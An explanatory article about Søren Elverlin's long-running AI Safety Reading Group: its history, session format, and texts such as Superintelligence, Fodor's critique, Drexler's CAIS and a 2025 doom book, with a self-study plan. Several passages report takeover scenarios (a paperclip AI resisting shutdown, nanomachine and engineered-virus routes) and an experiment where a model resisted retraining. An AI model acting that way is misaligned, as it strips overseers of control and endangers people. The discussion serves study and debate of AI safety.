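# Søren Elverlin's AI Safety Reading Group

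## The group's history and how a meeting runs

The AISafety.com Reading Group meets online to hear a summary of a text on AI safety and then discuss it. Søren Elverlin has run the group from Denmark since about 2016. Newcomers are welcome, and most of the summaries are on the group's YouTube channel. Sessions are numbered and normally cover one text each. Elverlin announced session 328 in autumn 2025.

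AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Alignment is the part of AI safety that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Much of the writing on both appears on two online forums: LessWrong, which grew up around the study of human reasoning, and the EA Forum, which serves effective altruism, a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can. Elverlin has told people about the group on both forums.

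According to *About us*, a preview copy of the AISafety.com team's page about itself, Elverlin set out in 2014 to find out whether the risk from AI was real. He founded AI Safety Danmark in 2016 and bought the AISafety.com domain in 2017. He still leads the website, which is now a directory of courses, communities, events and jobs in AI safety. In November 2018, AI Safety Danmark co-hosted *Ansvarlige algoritmer* (2018) ("Responsible algorithms"), a morning event on AI research and regulation at Christiansborg, the seat of the Danish parliament. The other hosts were parliament's education and research committee, the Danish engineers' association and the SIRI Commission, a Danish body concerned with AI.

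The finances of the group, the Danish organisation and the website are easy to confuse because the three share a founder or leader and have overlapping names. The website has had funding. When the team launched the directory, in the post *AISafety.com*, they credited Elverlin as "project owner and funder" and described a small budget that he paid for himself, with volunteers doing much of the work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-term survival, has since taken over with about $100,000 a year, which pays for one full-time salary, one part-time salary and costs such as hosting. The team does not mention the reading group among the grant's uses, and there is no known separate funding for the group.

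### From Skype to EA Gathertown

The date of the first session is not in the public record. The earliest stage Elverlin describes is a Skype group reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task. He described it in a comment under *Meetup : Superintellignce chapter 2*, which announced a group starting the same book at KTH, a university in Stockholm. His own group had followed the "Ambitious" plan in a reading guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. They liked the plan, especially its advice to split chapter 9 over two meetings.

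According to the same comment, Elverlin started making slides for a 30-minute summary only when the group got to chapter 7, so the talk that now opens every session seems to have been added partway through a book. The Stockholm organisers also planned a 30-minute summary of each chapter followed by free discussion, about every two weeks.

The earliest firm date for the group is January 2017, when Elverlin invited LessWrong readers to what he called a weekly reading group. The next meeting was on Wednesday 1 February, on an article by Kaj Sotala about how fast superintelligence could arrive. Elverlin could already link to a list of texts the group had covered, so it was running before 2017. A reasonable guess is that it started in mid-2016, the year he founded AI Safety Danmark.

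In the summer of 2019 Elverlin posted a new invitation on LessWrong, *AI Safety Reading Group*, with meetings still on Skype and on Wednesdays. Two years later, when someone asked in the comments whether the group still existed, he answered that it did, "though at a bi-weekly schedule", and that the next session was on 8 July. That was a Thursday, so the meeting day had changed too. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people into AI safety research, listed the group as meeting weekly, "usually Thursdays", on an undated page that was probably written between the invitation and Elverlin's reply.

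By autumn 2025 the group no longer met on Skype. According to *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*, it meets in EA Gathertown, an online space where effective altruists work alongside each other and talk. In March 2026 the AISafety.com team still listed the group as "Active" in its *Communities* directory.

| When | Day and time as announced | Where | Pace as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Wednesday, 19:45 UTC | Skype | Weekly |
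| Summer 2019 | Wednesday, 18:45 UTC | Skype | Weekly |
| Undated | Usually Thursday, 18:45 UTC | Not stated | Weekly |
| July 2021 | Thursday | Not stated | "Bi-weekly" |
| Autumn 2025 | Thursday, 20:45 Central European Time | EA Gathertown | "Every Thursday" |
| March 2026 | Not stated | Organised through Discord | Fortnightly |

Meetings have apparently stayed at 20:45 Danish time, Elverlin's local time, since 2017, although the platform, the day of the week and the pace have all changed. The UTC times in the table vary because Denmark is one hour ahead of UTC in winter and two hours ahead in summer, so 19:45 UTC in February and 18:45 UTC in August are both 20:45 in Denmark.

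### Is it weekly?

This has not been true over the group's whole history. The session numbers are enough to check this, assuming Elverlin has numbered the sessions consecutively from the start.

If the first session was on 1 July 2016 and session 327 was at the end of September 2025, the group averaged 0.68 sessions a week over about 483 weeks, or roughly two every three weeks. A start in January 2016 would lower the average to 0.64, and a start in January 2017, which is surely too late, would raise it to 0.72. Weekly meetings over the same 483 weeks would have produced about 480 sessions, and fortnightly meetings about 240.

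The simplest history that fits is a weekly group that later slowed to fortnightly. The change would have come around October 2019 if the group never skipped a date, or around March 2021 if it skipped one in ten for holidays and illness. Both dates are consistent with a 2019 invitation to weekly meetings and a 2021 comment about a slower schedule. This history is uncertain, since a long break or a second period of weekly meetings would give the same total.

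In the 2025 notices for sessions 327 and 328, the group meets "every Thursday" and chooses a paper for "the following week". Six months later, the AISafety.com team described the meetings as fortnightly in both *Communities* and *Media channels*, its list of forums, videos and newsletters. Perhaps the group sped up and then slowed down again, but it seems more likely that the notices reuse old text. The sentence about the following week appears nearly word for word on the group's much older EA Forum page, *AISafety.com Reading Group*, which still gives Skype as the way to join. Elverlin evidently updated the platform in the notices, but he may never have updated the meeting frequency. It is safest to assume the group meets every second Thursday and to check before attending.

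The highest session number in the forum notices is 328, and the latest dated statements that the group is running are on the two directory pages from March. If the group has kept meeting fortnightly with some holidays, the count in December 2026 would be about 350. The date of the newest video on the YouTube channel is a quicker way to check whether the group is still active.

### What happens in a session

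A session begins with small talk and a round of introductions. The host then summarizes the text in a talk with slides. Elverlin put the talk's length at roughly 20 minutes on the EA Forum page and roughly half an hour in the 2025 notices. People then discuss the text, followed by whatever else they want to talk about. At the end they decide together what to read next. Elverlin announces a starting time but no finishing time.

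In his 2017 invitation, Elverlin explained that he published slides before each meeting and presented the article himself, so people could join without having read it. Most reading groups depend on members having done the reading, and those who haven't had time either bluff or stay home. Elverlin's slides let people see beforehand what the text argues and look up unfamiliar terms. The talk then takes everyone through the argument in the same order, just before the discussion. People who have read the text can compare their understanding of it with another careful reader's.

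The drawback is that if half the room knows the text only through the summary, the discussion is partly about the summary. A listener who spots a flaw in the argument can't be sure whether it comes from the original or the slides, and only someone who has read the original can settle it. Reading is therefore optional for any one person, but a few people still need to do it. It's also unclear whether Elverlin still shares slides in advance. He mentioned it in 2017, and the 2025 notices contain nothing about it.

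Guests sometimes present their own research, as Stuart Armstrong did in 2019. For session 328, Elverlin prepared a joint presentation with Petr Kašpárek, who had written a long critique of the chapter under discussion. An earlier version of *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328* listed Kašpárek's critique as the topic, with him there for a joint presentation or response. The later version made the chapter the main reading and the critique optional, with a point-by-point discussion to follow. Elverlin added that the two had worked hard to understand each other, "even if we disagree about the conclusion".

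The group uploads the presentation to YouTube, but neither the EA Forum page nor the 2025 notices mention a recording of the introductions or the discussion. Elverlin hasn't explained why the group publishes only the presentation, but this lets people ask basic questions or change their minds mid-sentence without leaving a permanent video of it. People who weren't there get the host's account of the text but miss the objections. Occasionally the presentation isn't uploaded either. The guest Eric Drexler, for example, asked Elverlin not to upload a recording.

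### How to join now

In the notice for session 328, Elverlin linked to the group's server on Discord, a chat platform, and wrote that most of the coordination happens there. In *Communities*, the AISafety.com team identifies it as the server of Alignment Ecosystem Development, a volunteer project that builds websites and other shared tools for people in AI safety. A newcomer can join the server to find out the date and text of the next session, then go to EA Gathertown on the evening of the session. Neither the notices nor the directory mentions a fee, an application or any required background.

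The EA Forum page gives the misleading impression that the group has ended. Its instructions are to add Elverlin as a contact on Skype, which Microsoft closed in May 2025, and its list of upcoming events is empty. However, the page also points to the AI Safety Danmark group on Facebook, and the AISafety.com team still listed Facebook among the group's platforms in March 2026.

The meeting time, 20:45 in Denmark, suits most of Europe. For most of the year, that is 14:45 in New York and 11:45 in California, which is awkward for anyone with a normal job. In India it is after midnight. People in those places may have to rely on the recordings.

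### Why it has lasted, and what could end it

Nine years is a long run for an online reading group. Elverlin has not publicly explained why this one kept going, so the reasons have to be inferred. A useful comparison is the group that Katja Grace ran on LessWrong for MIRI, which read the same book that Elverlin's group read when it met on Skype. Starting on 15 September 2014, Grace posted a summary of about half a chapter each week, with notes and questions, and readers discussed it in the comments. The plan had 29 weekly parts, running to the end of March 2015, and the group ended when it finished the book.

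Grace's group ended as planned, since she had promised to take readers through one book. Her notes were also meant to serve as material for MIRI's final reading guide. The two groups are unusually easy to compare because both worked through *Superintelligence* with a preliminary guide from MIRI. Grace's group stopped at the last chapter, while Elverlin's moved on to articles. Once Elverlin's group was choosing its next text at the end of each meeting, it had no fixed endpoint or syllabus, so a person who missed three months could come back without catching up.

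A fixed course through a book also tends to lose people. Two of Grace's posts from November and December 2014 drew 33 and 51 comments, while three from March 2015 drew 12, 21 and 21. Five posts are thin evidence, and the later chapters may have been less fun to argue about, but one would expect a decline when each week builds on the last. A group that reads a new text every time can replace the people who drift away, and having its own entry in a widely used directory presumably helps.

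The group has probably also lasted partly because it needs little money. A call, a chat server and a video channel cost little or nothing, so there was no grant whose loss could have closed it. Preparing the summaries probably takes a lot of work, though. Eitan, a student organiser in Buenos Aires, reported on the EA Forum that preparing one introductory talk on AI safety took about five hours for the slides and another hour and a half for practice, even with an existing talk to build on. Elverlin hasn't said how long his summaries take him. If each took half as long as that talk, 300 of them would take nearly 1,000 hours.

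In a reply in the same thread, Elverlin wrote that he too was practising how to give good presentations and introductions to AI safety, and he offered his presentation number 293 as an example. That practice may be one reason he keeps the group going, though he was talking about presentations and didn't say it was why the group exists.

The host matters more than any of these reasons. A group with no end date, syllabus or costs can still end after two months, and many presumably have, leaving too little record for comparison. The most visible difference here is that the same host turned up at the same hour for nine years. How long the group has lasted doesn't show how large it is. The notices contain no attendance figures, and a group can reach session 328 with thirty regulars or with four.

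The group's dependence on Elverlin is a risk. He has written the invitations and given many of the summaries, and for years people joined through his personal Skype account. The notices don't list a deputy. In an EA Forum discussion, he gave a 5% probability to nothing dramatic happening in AI before 2031, and said that in that case he was 80% certain he would dramatically reduce his involvement in AI safety. Multiplying the two gives a 4% chance that he steps back for that reason. He wasn't talking about the reading group specifically, and the figure leaves out ordinary reasons for stopping, such as a new job or tiredness.

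The second risk exists even when the group is running well. Regular listeners hear most of the field's arguments in the words of one host, and he has firm opinions. On the EA Forum, Elverlin has called the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies "safety-washing" and estimated that delaying AI by five years would cut existential risk by about ten percentage points. Opinion within AI safety is divided on these views. Nothing suggests that he summarises opponents unfairly, and it is a good sign that he prepared a session together with a critic. But the group doesn't upload the discussion, where the people best placed to object to his summaries could do so.

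## What the group has read, through four examples

The group has read academic papers, forum posts, attacks on the whole case for AI risk, and books, which it reads a chapter at a time. It has also invited authors to explain their work. Elverlin's forum posts name only about a dozen of the more than 300 texts, but he has kept a fuller list on the group's website. His forum posts don't cover the 2026 texts, so the YouTube channel is the place to look for those.

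One of the texts he names is "Another (outer) alignment failure story", Paul Christiano's fictional account of a world that gradually loses control of its AI systems. Another is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Hard problem of corrigibility", about building an AI that would want its makers to correct it. On the day of that session, Elverlin reported in *Søren Elverlin's Shortform* that he had tried Yudkowsky's suggested prompt on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The prompt didn't seem to make GPT-4 more corrigible. GPT-4 treated it as a request to look for design errors in itself.

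In the summer of 2019 Elverlin could already list nine past guests, including Christiano and Eric Drexler, whose session is discussed below. The others were Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who work on the mathematical side of alignment; Rohin Shah, who wrote a widely read newsletter about the field; Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence; Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance; and Robin Hanson, an economist who has argued for years against the idea that one AI will suddenly get far ahead of everyone else. Stuart Armstrong was due next, with a research agenda on working out what a person prefers in a form an AI could use. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, followed a few months later. Elverlin announced in *Q&A with Stuart Russell in AISafety.com Reading Group* that Russell would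 take questions about *Human Compatible*, a book on building AI systems that stay uncertain about what people want.

### *Superintelligence*, a chapter at a time

The earliest text known from the group's record is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and much of what the group read later defends or replies to it. Bostrom argues that people will probably build a superintelligence within decades or perhaps a century or more. The first such system might improve so quickly that nobody could stop it, a position he calls a decisive strategic advantage. Its actions would then depend on its goals, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His stock example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would still have reasons to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off, because both would help it make paperclips.

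The step that critics attack most is the speed. Bostrom calls the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff, and describes its pace with a simple equation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the AI's intelligence, O is the optimisation power (the skilled effort going into improving it) and R is the recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists further improvement). If the AI does most of the work on itself, so that O = cI for some constant c, and R stays fixed, then dI/dt = (c/R)I and growth is exponential. If improvement instead gets harder in proportion to the intelligence already reached, so that R = rI, the I cancels and growth is linear. Growth therefore depends heavily on how R changes, which nobody knew when Bostrom wrote. Even if growth is exponential, the doubling time is (R/c) × ln 2, which could be a day or ten years.

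The group spread chapter 9 over two meetings. It is about the control problem and divides naturally into limiting what an AI can do and shaping its goals. Elverlin's slides start at chapter 7, which introduces the orthogonality thesis, so they don't cover chapter 4, which contains the takeoff argument.

Katja Grace's weekly notes fill that gap, and Elverlin pointed the Stockholm readers to the comments from her group in *Meetup : Superintellignce chapter 2*. The notes are also a useful check on the book. Grace (2014) wrote *Superintelligence 6* for a MIRI reading group, but she found the chapter's case for a faster takeoff weak. Bostrom suggests that an AI might improve suddenly by moving onto spare hardware or reading a large stock of unused text. Grace thought that developers had probably used up both already, and that each could give only a single boost. The remaining argument for a faster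 takeoff is the growth of optimization power (O). People get interested in a project, and it grows until the AI drives most of its own improvement, which then feeds on itself. Reading the chapter with Grace's notes should show readers which assumption to argue about.

### James Fodor's critique

In December 2018 James Fodor posted a five-part critique of *Superintelligence* on the EA Forum. He first complains that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the whole range of human mental abilities, a single quantity rather like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. Fodor thinks the argument needs a different sense at each stage. Self-improvement grows exponentially only if intelligence is one quantity that can feed back on itself. He finds the orthogonality thesis plausible for a planner but much less so for an AI with every human ability, since those abilities include reflecting on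 one's own goals and asking what makes a life good.

In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, Fodor (2018) accepts that superintelligence is likely to arrive eventually, but he rejects a takeoff lasting days or hours and says Bostrom's arguments for one are circular. One of these arguments is content overhang, in which a new AI rapidly becomes more capable by reading everything people have written. Fodor replies that the bottleneck is working out how to build the next, better AI, and that fast reading only matters if that part is already fast. He replies similarly to the suggestion that one lagging component might suddenly catch up and make the rest of the system work, saying that Bostrom gives no reason to expect the component to improve within days. As for spare hardware, Fodor argues that researchers with a promising system would already be running it on the best machines they could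 get.

Fodor then argues that even a very capable AI would be slow to take over. Developing new technology takes experiments, and thinking faster doesn't make cells grow or metal cool more quickly. An AI building factories would also need raw materials, energy, permits and lawyers. He expects this to take many years, perhaps decades.

The group spent two sessions on the critique. Elverlin told Fodor in a comment that it raised many interesting points and that he had answered it paragraph by paragraph. He linked to the two recordings but didn't summarise his answer. Other commenters replied to the critique in writing.

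One of them, Denkenberger, answered with a scenario from Yudkowsky in which an AI emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory and gets back proteins that assemble themselves into tiny machines. Denkenberger estimated that if such machines doubled every 100 seconds, they could produce a million nuclear missiles in about two hours. Another commenter calculated that getting the uranium from seawater would take 18 cubic kilometres of water per bomb. The commenter's own figures actually give a tenth of that, but a million bombs would still take about half the water in the Mediterranean. Denkenberger conceded the point about uranium and replied that an AI could threaten people with engineered viruses instead. The underlying disagreement is about whether an AI would need heavy industry to take over, in which case Fodor's delays would be hard to avoid.

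Another reply is that Bostrom also discusses a moderate takeoff, over months or years, and thinks one project might still end up far ahead of the rest. Fodor's case against a takeoff in days is strong, but it applies much less to one that takes two years, and governments could easily fail to react in that time. A learner can get a lot from this example by reading Part 2, writing down which of Fodor's points seem strongest, and then checking whether Elverlin's recorded answer deals with them.

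### Eric Drexler and Comprehensive AI Services

Fodor accepted Bostrom's picture of a single powerful agent and argued about its speed. Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the picture itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report, he objects that researchers studying superintelligence usually assume a mind with goals of its own, an idea they take from an idealised model of human decision-makers. In his view, actual AI systems are quite unlike minds. People build them through research and development, and they perform tasks.

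In his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler argues that today's AI systems provide services by doing tasks, and that future ones will automate more of the tasks people do. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so developers can automate that too, and technology then helps to improve technology. The end point is a set of services that covers practically everything, including the creation of new services. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. He uses "comprehensive" in place of the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for one AI that can do whatever a person can. With CAIS, a society could have superhuman abilities in every field without any single AI that had plans for the world.

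The usual objection is that people will build agents anyway. In "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", the writer Gwern Branwen argued that a system that can choose its own actions is worth more to its owner and can also learn better by choosing what to look at. One reader of Drexler's work later argued that services may be all a productive economy needs, but a person who simply wants more money would pay for an agent that earns it.

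Before Drexler's session, Elverlin compiled a document with most of the questions, including Gwern's objection, but there wasn't time for the last few. Because Drexler had asked Elverlin not to upload a recording, someone who had missed the session asked under *AI Safety Reading Group* whether anybody had kept notes. Another reader wondered whether Drexler was worried about having to stand by answers given on the spot, and suggested a transcript he could edit. Drexler's actual reason for the request isn't public.

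A participant wrote up two of the answers from memory. Elverlin raised Gwern's objection and treated the contrast between tools and agents as one between distributed and centralised processing. Drexler said these were different contrasts, then discussed the second, which he thought unimportant. He said that even within one neural network, different processes switch on for different tasks, and one could regard each as a service. The participant thought Elverlin and Drexler had misunderstood each other and that nobody had addressed the question of tools and agents.

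The second answer was about Drexler's confidence that AI could keep advancing without theoretical breakthroughs. He expected steady improvement on particular tasks, and said that a system good at counting the leaves on a tree wouldn't be good at steering a Mars rover, even if the same learning algorithm had produced both. The participant couldn't find a clear argument for this. The claim now looks wrong, since a single large language model can do a huge variety of unrelated tasks. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler wrote that such models had developed very differently from anything he anticipated, although he still thought his general account of how AI development is organised fitted quite well.

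One person's memory is weak evidence of what Drexler said, but the session is a good example of what can go wrong with live questions. Elverlin had prepared and Drexler knew the subject very well, yet the main objection went unanswered because Elverlin changed the question slightly as he asked it. Drexler's report is a better source for his view, and the prepared questions are useful alongside it because readers can look for the answers in the text.

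### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

By autumn 2025 the group was discussing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. Session 327 was on a review of the book by the AI safety researcher Nina Panickssery, and session 328 was on chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For".

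The chapter's argument starts from evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving offspring, but it produced people who want other things. They invented sucralose to enjoy sweetness without the calories, and birth control to have sex without having children. Someone watching early humans could hardly have predicted either invention. Yudkowsky and Soares think training an AI works similarly. Developers select for good performance, and the system ends up with preferences that have a complicated, unpredictable connection to what they selected for. A second training run might produce different preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a powerful enough AI would pursue its preferences at humanity's expense.

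In *Book review*, Panickssery (2025) shares the worry that superintelligence could be dangerous. Her general objection is that the book's authors keep moving from "this is possible" to "this will happen". For example, they point out that people correctly predicted flight and nuclear weapons because physics allowed them. She calls this a selection effect, since one should ask how many of the things physics allows ever come about. Rob Bensinger of MIRI told her that the authors meant inventions that look feasible and worth a great effort. She thought this made the claim more plausible but harder to assess.

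Panickssery accepts chapter 4's claim that training can produce a system with goals other than the one it was trained on. A network trained to predict text can already work towards writing a poem or a piece of software, but it pursues such a goal only when somebody asks it to. The chapter's argument depends on the AI having a single goal that stays the same in every context and that it pursues without limit, and Panickssery finds no good argument that training would produce one. More training may lead to more general solutions, but it doesn't follow that the most general solution is one fixed goal, let alone an alien one, when people choose the training data. If a unifying goal did emerge, she thinks it would more likely resemble "follow the human's instruction", which is common to most of the training.

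She also disputes one of the book's pieces of evidence, an experiment in which an Anthropic model tried to avoid retraining. The researchers had first trained the model to be harmless, and it resisted training to be harmful, so it was protecting a goal they had given it. Her correction is fair, but the experiment still supports a narrower worry, that a model may hold on to whatever its first training gave it, including mistakes. Her evidence that models generally behave as their training would suggest is about the models of 2025 and is worth checking against newer ones.

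Elverlin commented under the review that the group considered it one of the best responses to the book's actual arguments. He had recorded a presentation of his own response and asked Panickssery what she thought of his points.

The next session covered the disputed chapter, with one of its critics present. In *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*, Elverlin linked to Petr Kašpárek's critique and called it substantial, but didn't outline its argument. Other critics mostly attack the same step in the argument as Panickssery. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the reviewer calls the claim that AI systems will be badly misaligned however people train them "barely justified", and asks why AIs should develop bizarre tastes when nearly all living things have ordinary ones.

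Christiano's objection, made before the book came out, is more precise. Evolution wasn't trying to make people who cared about reproduction, and it couldn't step in when things went wrong. A closer comparison would be a breeding programme for friendliness, run by careful people who checked each generation. Christiano thinks this might well work until the animals were far more capable than humans are now. He accepts that it would probably fail somewhere, so the remaining dispute is over whether it fails before or after AI systems can help with the problem.

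### Who chooses the texts, and who presents them

The group picks its texts one meeting at a time, so the reading follows the interests of whoever turned up and what people are arguing about that month. That is why two sessions in a row could be spent on a newly published book. It also means nobody is responsible for balance, and a topic that bores the regulars may never come up.

Elverlin thinks advanced AI will very probably be a catastrophe. On the EA Forum he has argued that milder outcomes, in which people lose control but live on, are unstable, because those in power have no reason to keep people who are useless to them and in their way. But about a third of the texts he names attack the standard case for catastrophe. Drexler and Hanson both came as guests, and the group spent two full sessions on Fodor's work.

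In most sessions Elverlin both summarises the text and responds to it, and his patience with critics varies. He once described his presentation on an interview with the computer scientist Ernie Davis as his "most strident and impolite" yet. Davis had said that an AI with common sense would realise there was no point in turning the world into paperclips. Elverlin told the group that this was fundamentally mistaken and sounded like it came from someone who hadn't read *Superintelligence*. He admitted afterwards that this was an attack on the person and said it pained him, but he thought it important to say so openly.

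Davis's remark is close to Fodor's objection to the orthogonality thesis, which Fodor reached after reading the book and sorting out three meanings of "intelligence". The objection has decent replies, such as one commenter's point to Fodor that history has plenty of brilliant people with a deep knowledge of moral philosophy and terrible aims. But a newcomer who heard only the Davis session and hadn't read Fodor could easily mistake the objection for a beginner's error.

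Elverlin told both Fodor and Panickssery about his responses, which gave them a chance to object, but only after the recording was finished. Kašpárek worked on the talk with Elverlin, so he could correct a misreading of his critique before the audience heard it. Session 328 is probably the best place to start for someone who wants to hear a sceptic's case as the sceptic would put it.

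## Using the sessions and recordings for self-study

A person studying alone can attend a session live, watch a recording alongside the text it covers, or search the archive for a particular paper or author. A recording is the better place to start for most people, because they can choose the text and work through it at their own pace.

### Attending, watching and searching

Learners can ask questions and get answers only in a live session. Live sessions suit people who already know the standard arguments and are free on a European evening. They have no set finishing time, so two hours is a sensible amount to set aside, plus time for the reading. It's worth rearranging an evening when an author is coming, as when Elverlin invited Stuart Russell. But learners rarely get to pick the text, and nobody will notice a misunderstanding they don't mention.

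A recording suits people in awkward time zones and beginners who would rather not ask basic questions in front of strangers. Watching one takes about 45 minutes with pauses, on top of one to three hours of reading. The recording doesn't include the discussion, so learners have to think of objections themselves or find them in published criticism.

Searching the archive suits someone who already has a question, such as a student writing about Drexler. Ten minutes should be enough to look for a title on the YouTube channel and in the group's website list of texts, which Elverlin described in 2019 as a full list. The group may have discussed a text even if it's missing from the channel, since Drexler's own session wasn't recorded. Someone who searches also starts in the middle of an argument and may not know its earlier steps.

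Finding a passing remark takes a transcript, because titles don't help. The *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, a public collection of 14,271 documents maintained by volunteers at the AI safety project StampyAI, lists the group's YouTube channel among its sources. Every entry has a field for the full text, so the dataset may well include searchable transcripts of Elverlin's talks, but its description doesn't confirm this or give a count for each channel. Anyone who can run a few lines of Python can check by downloading the collection, which is about 485 megabytes, and searching it for the group's name. The maintainers warn that the LessWrong posts in it give too much weight to doom, so the number of search results for an argument is not a guide to how many researchers accept it.

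The simpler option is to search YouTube's generated transcripts, available for most videos, in a browser, one video at a time. These transcripts often garble names, so an ordinary but distinctive word from the text is a better search term than "Kašpárek".

### How to study one text

1. Read the text, then close it.
2. Write down its main claim from memory in a sentence or two, and one objection that would matter if it were right.
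3. Watch the summary and pause wherever it differs from the notes.
4. Go back to the text to settle each difference.
5. Take whatever is still unsettled to a live session, or post it under the original article.

Readers need to do the writing before they watch the recording, because a clear talk makes an argument feel familiar, and it's easy to mistake familiarity for understanding.

James Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* is a good text to practise on, because Fodor sums up his case in a small table. In it he rates how plausible four of Bostrom's outcomes are under each of his three senses of "intelligence". A quick takeoff is "highly unlikely" if intelligence means the whole range of human abilities, but "likely" if it is a single quantity. An AI with absurd goals is "highly unlikely" under the first sense, "unclear" under the second, and likely only if intelligence means skill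 at prediction and planning. The main claim to write down is that no single sense makes all four outcomes likely.

A learner might then object that runaway growth doesn't need a single quantity. One commenter made this point to Fodor, and it's easy to check with two abilities, x and y, that each improve only the other:

dx/dt = ay and dy/dt = bx

If a and b are positive, both abilities eventually grow exponentially at the rate √(ab), although neither improves itself. This requires only one positive eigenvalue (roughly, one of the system's possible growth rates), and the eigenvalues here are √(ab) and −√(ab). The commenter thought they all had to be positive. Fodor replied that Bostrom doesn't make this argument, and that with dozens of abilities some could hold others back.

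The learner can now listen to Elverlin's recorded answer and check whether he deals with several abilities or assumes just one. If he assumes one, that is a good question to take to the group. The learner could also write to Fodor, who replied in detail to several written comments under Part 1, though apparently not to the two recordings Elverlin linked there.

### A six-week plan

The plan below uses texts the group has covered and pairs each with a critic. The hours are estimates for someone who reads at an ordinary pace and follows all five steps.

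| Week | Argument | Critic | Recording | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Superintelligence*, chapter 7, on what an AI might want | *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* | First of the two on Fodor | 5 |
| 2 | Kaj Sotala, "How Feasible is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?" | Fodor's Part 2 | Second of the two on Fodor | 6 |
| 3 | Drexler's workshop slides on AI services | Gwern Branwen, "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" | None | 4 |
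| 4 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, chapter 4 | Petr Kašpárek's critique | Session 328 | 4 |
| 5 | Nina Panickssery's review of the same book | Elverlin's response | Session 327 | 4 |
| 6 | Whatever the group reads next | One the learner finds | Live session | 5 |

Week 2 is longer because Sotala's article is old and the learner should spend an hour on recent evidence. Elverlin published slides for that session, and the channel may also have a recording. Week 3 has no summary, so the learner should write one, then try to answer Elverlin's prepared questions as Drexler would. By week 6 the learner should be able to find a critic without help, and a live session is a good place to try out the objection.

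Anyone who wants a more recent opposing view can add *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) to week 5. The three wrote it in reply to people who think their work will destroy the world, and published it through Mechanize, their AI company. They have an obvious stake in the answer, but so do most people who write on this subject. The forum notices don't mention a session on the essay, so a learner could suggest one.

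### How this goes wrong

The sessions aren't in a teaching order, so the easiest mistake is to treat the channel as a course and start at the oldest video. For example, Panickssery's review was the topic of *AISafety.com Reading Group session 327*, one session before the chapter she disputes. A person following the upload order would hear the reply before the argument, so the plan reverses them. A listener who keeps hearing terms that nobody explains has probably made this mistake. One remedy is Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List*, which an AI safety organisation used with the fellows on a strategy programme. Its compiler calls the selection opinionated and not comprehensive, but the readings were chosen to teach a subject.

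Watching a recording without reading the text is harder to notice, because it feels like progress. A good test of whether someone has learned more than the summary on the slides is to wait a week and then write out the argument in five sentences, including one example that wasn't on the slides.

A learner who relies on one host may also pick up his sense of what isn't worth studying. Elverlin wrote on the EA Forum that "no decision-relevant conclusions" follow from tests like Cybench and RE-Bench, which measure how well AI systems can hack and do AI research. He may be right that governments already know enough to act, but measuring what AI systems can do is a large branch of AI safety, and someone who heard only his side might never look at it. A sign of this problem is that the learner can predict Elverlin's objection to a critic but not the critic's answer.

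Old sessions can also mislead when the summary was accurate. When Elverlin scheduled Sotala's article in early 2017, AI systems were doing very little AI research, so people had to argue about the speed of AI progress mostly from theory and analogy. That has changed, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the text to read beside the old session. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave it access to internal information.

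The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing the research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

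In Bostrom's equation, AI now supplies a growing part of O, the effort that goes into improving AI. Anyone who still thinks of this feedback as pure speculation after a 2017 session is badly out of date. But a doubling in the rate of progress is far from a takeoff within days, which was Fodor's main target, so much of his Part 2 still holds. With any session more than a year old, it helps to separate the arguments from the claims about what current systems can do, since the claims usually become outdated first. Redwood Research suggests a similar exercise, checking which of a text's predictions have fared well. The AISafety.com team's *Media channels* includes a newsletter that is useful for keeping up, *AI Safety at the Frontier*, in which the Anthropic researcher Johannes Gasteiger picks out each month's most interesting papers.

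The last problem is that the group sets no exercises and marks no work, so a reader can end up with six weeks of notes and no corrections. A friend who reads the same texts would help, and so would posting a page of notes on a forum and asking what's wrong with it. Someone who knows they won't do either would probably be better off joining a course.

### Other groups and courses

*Reflections on Lens Academy* is a participant's detailed account of Lens Academy's six-week introductory course, which works through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in order. After each chapter, participants write down everything they remember, then say what confused them and which claims they doubted. They then answer questions that ask them to explain or assess the reasoning, and an AI tutor comments on their answers. Participants also belong to a small Discord group and have a partner who checks each week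 that they have done the reading.

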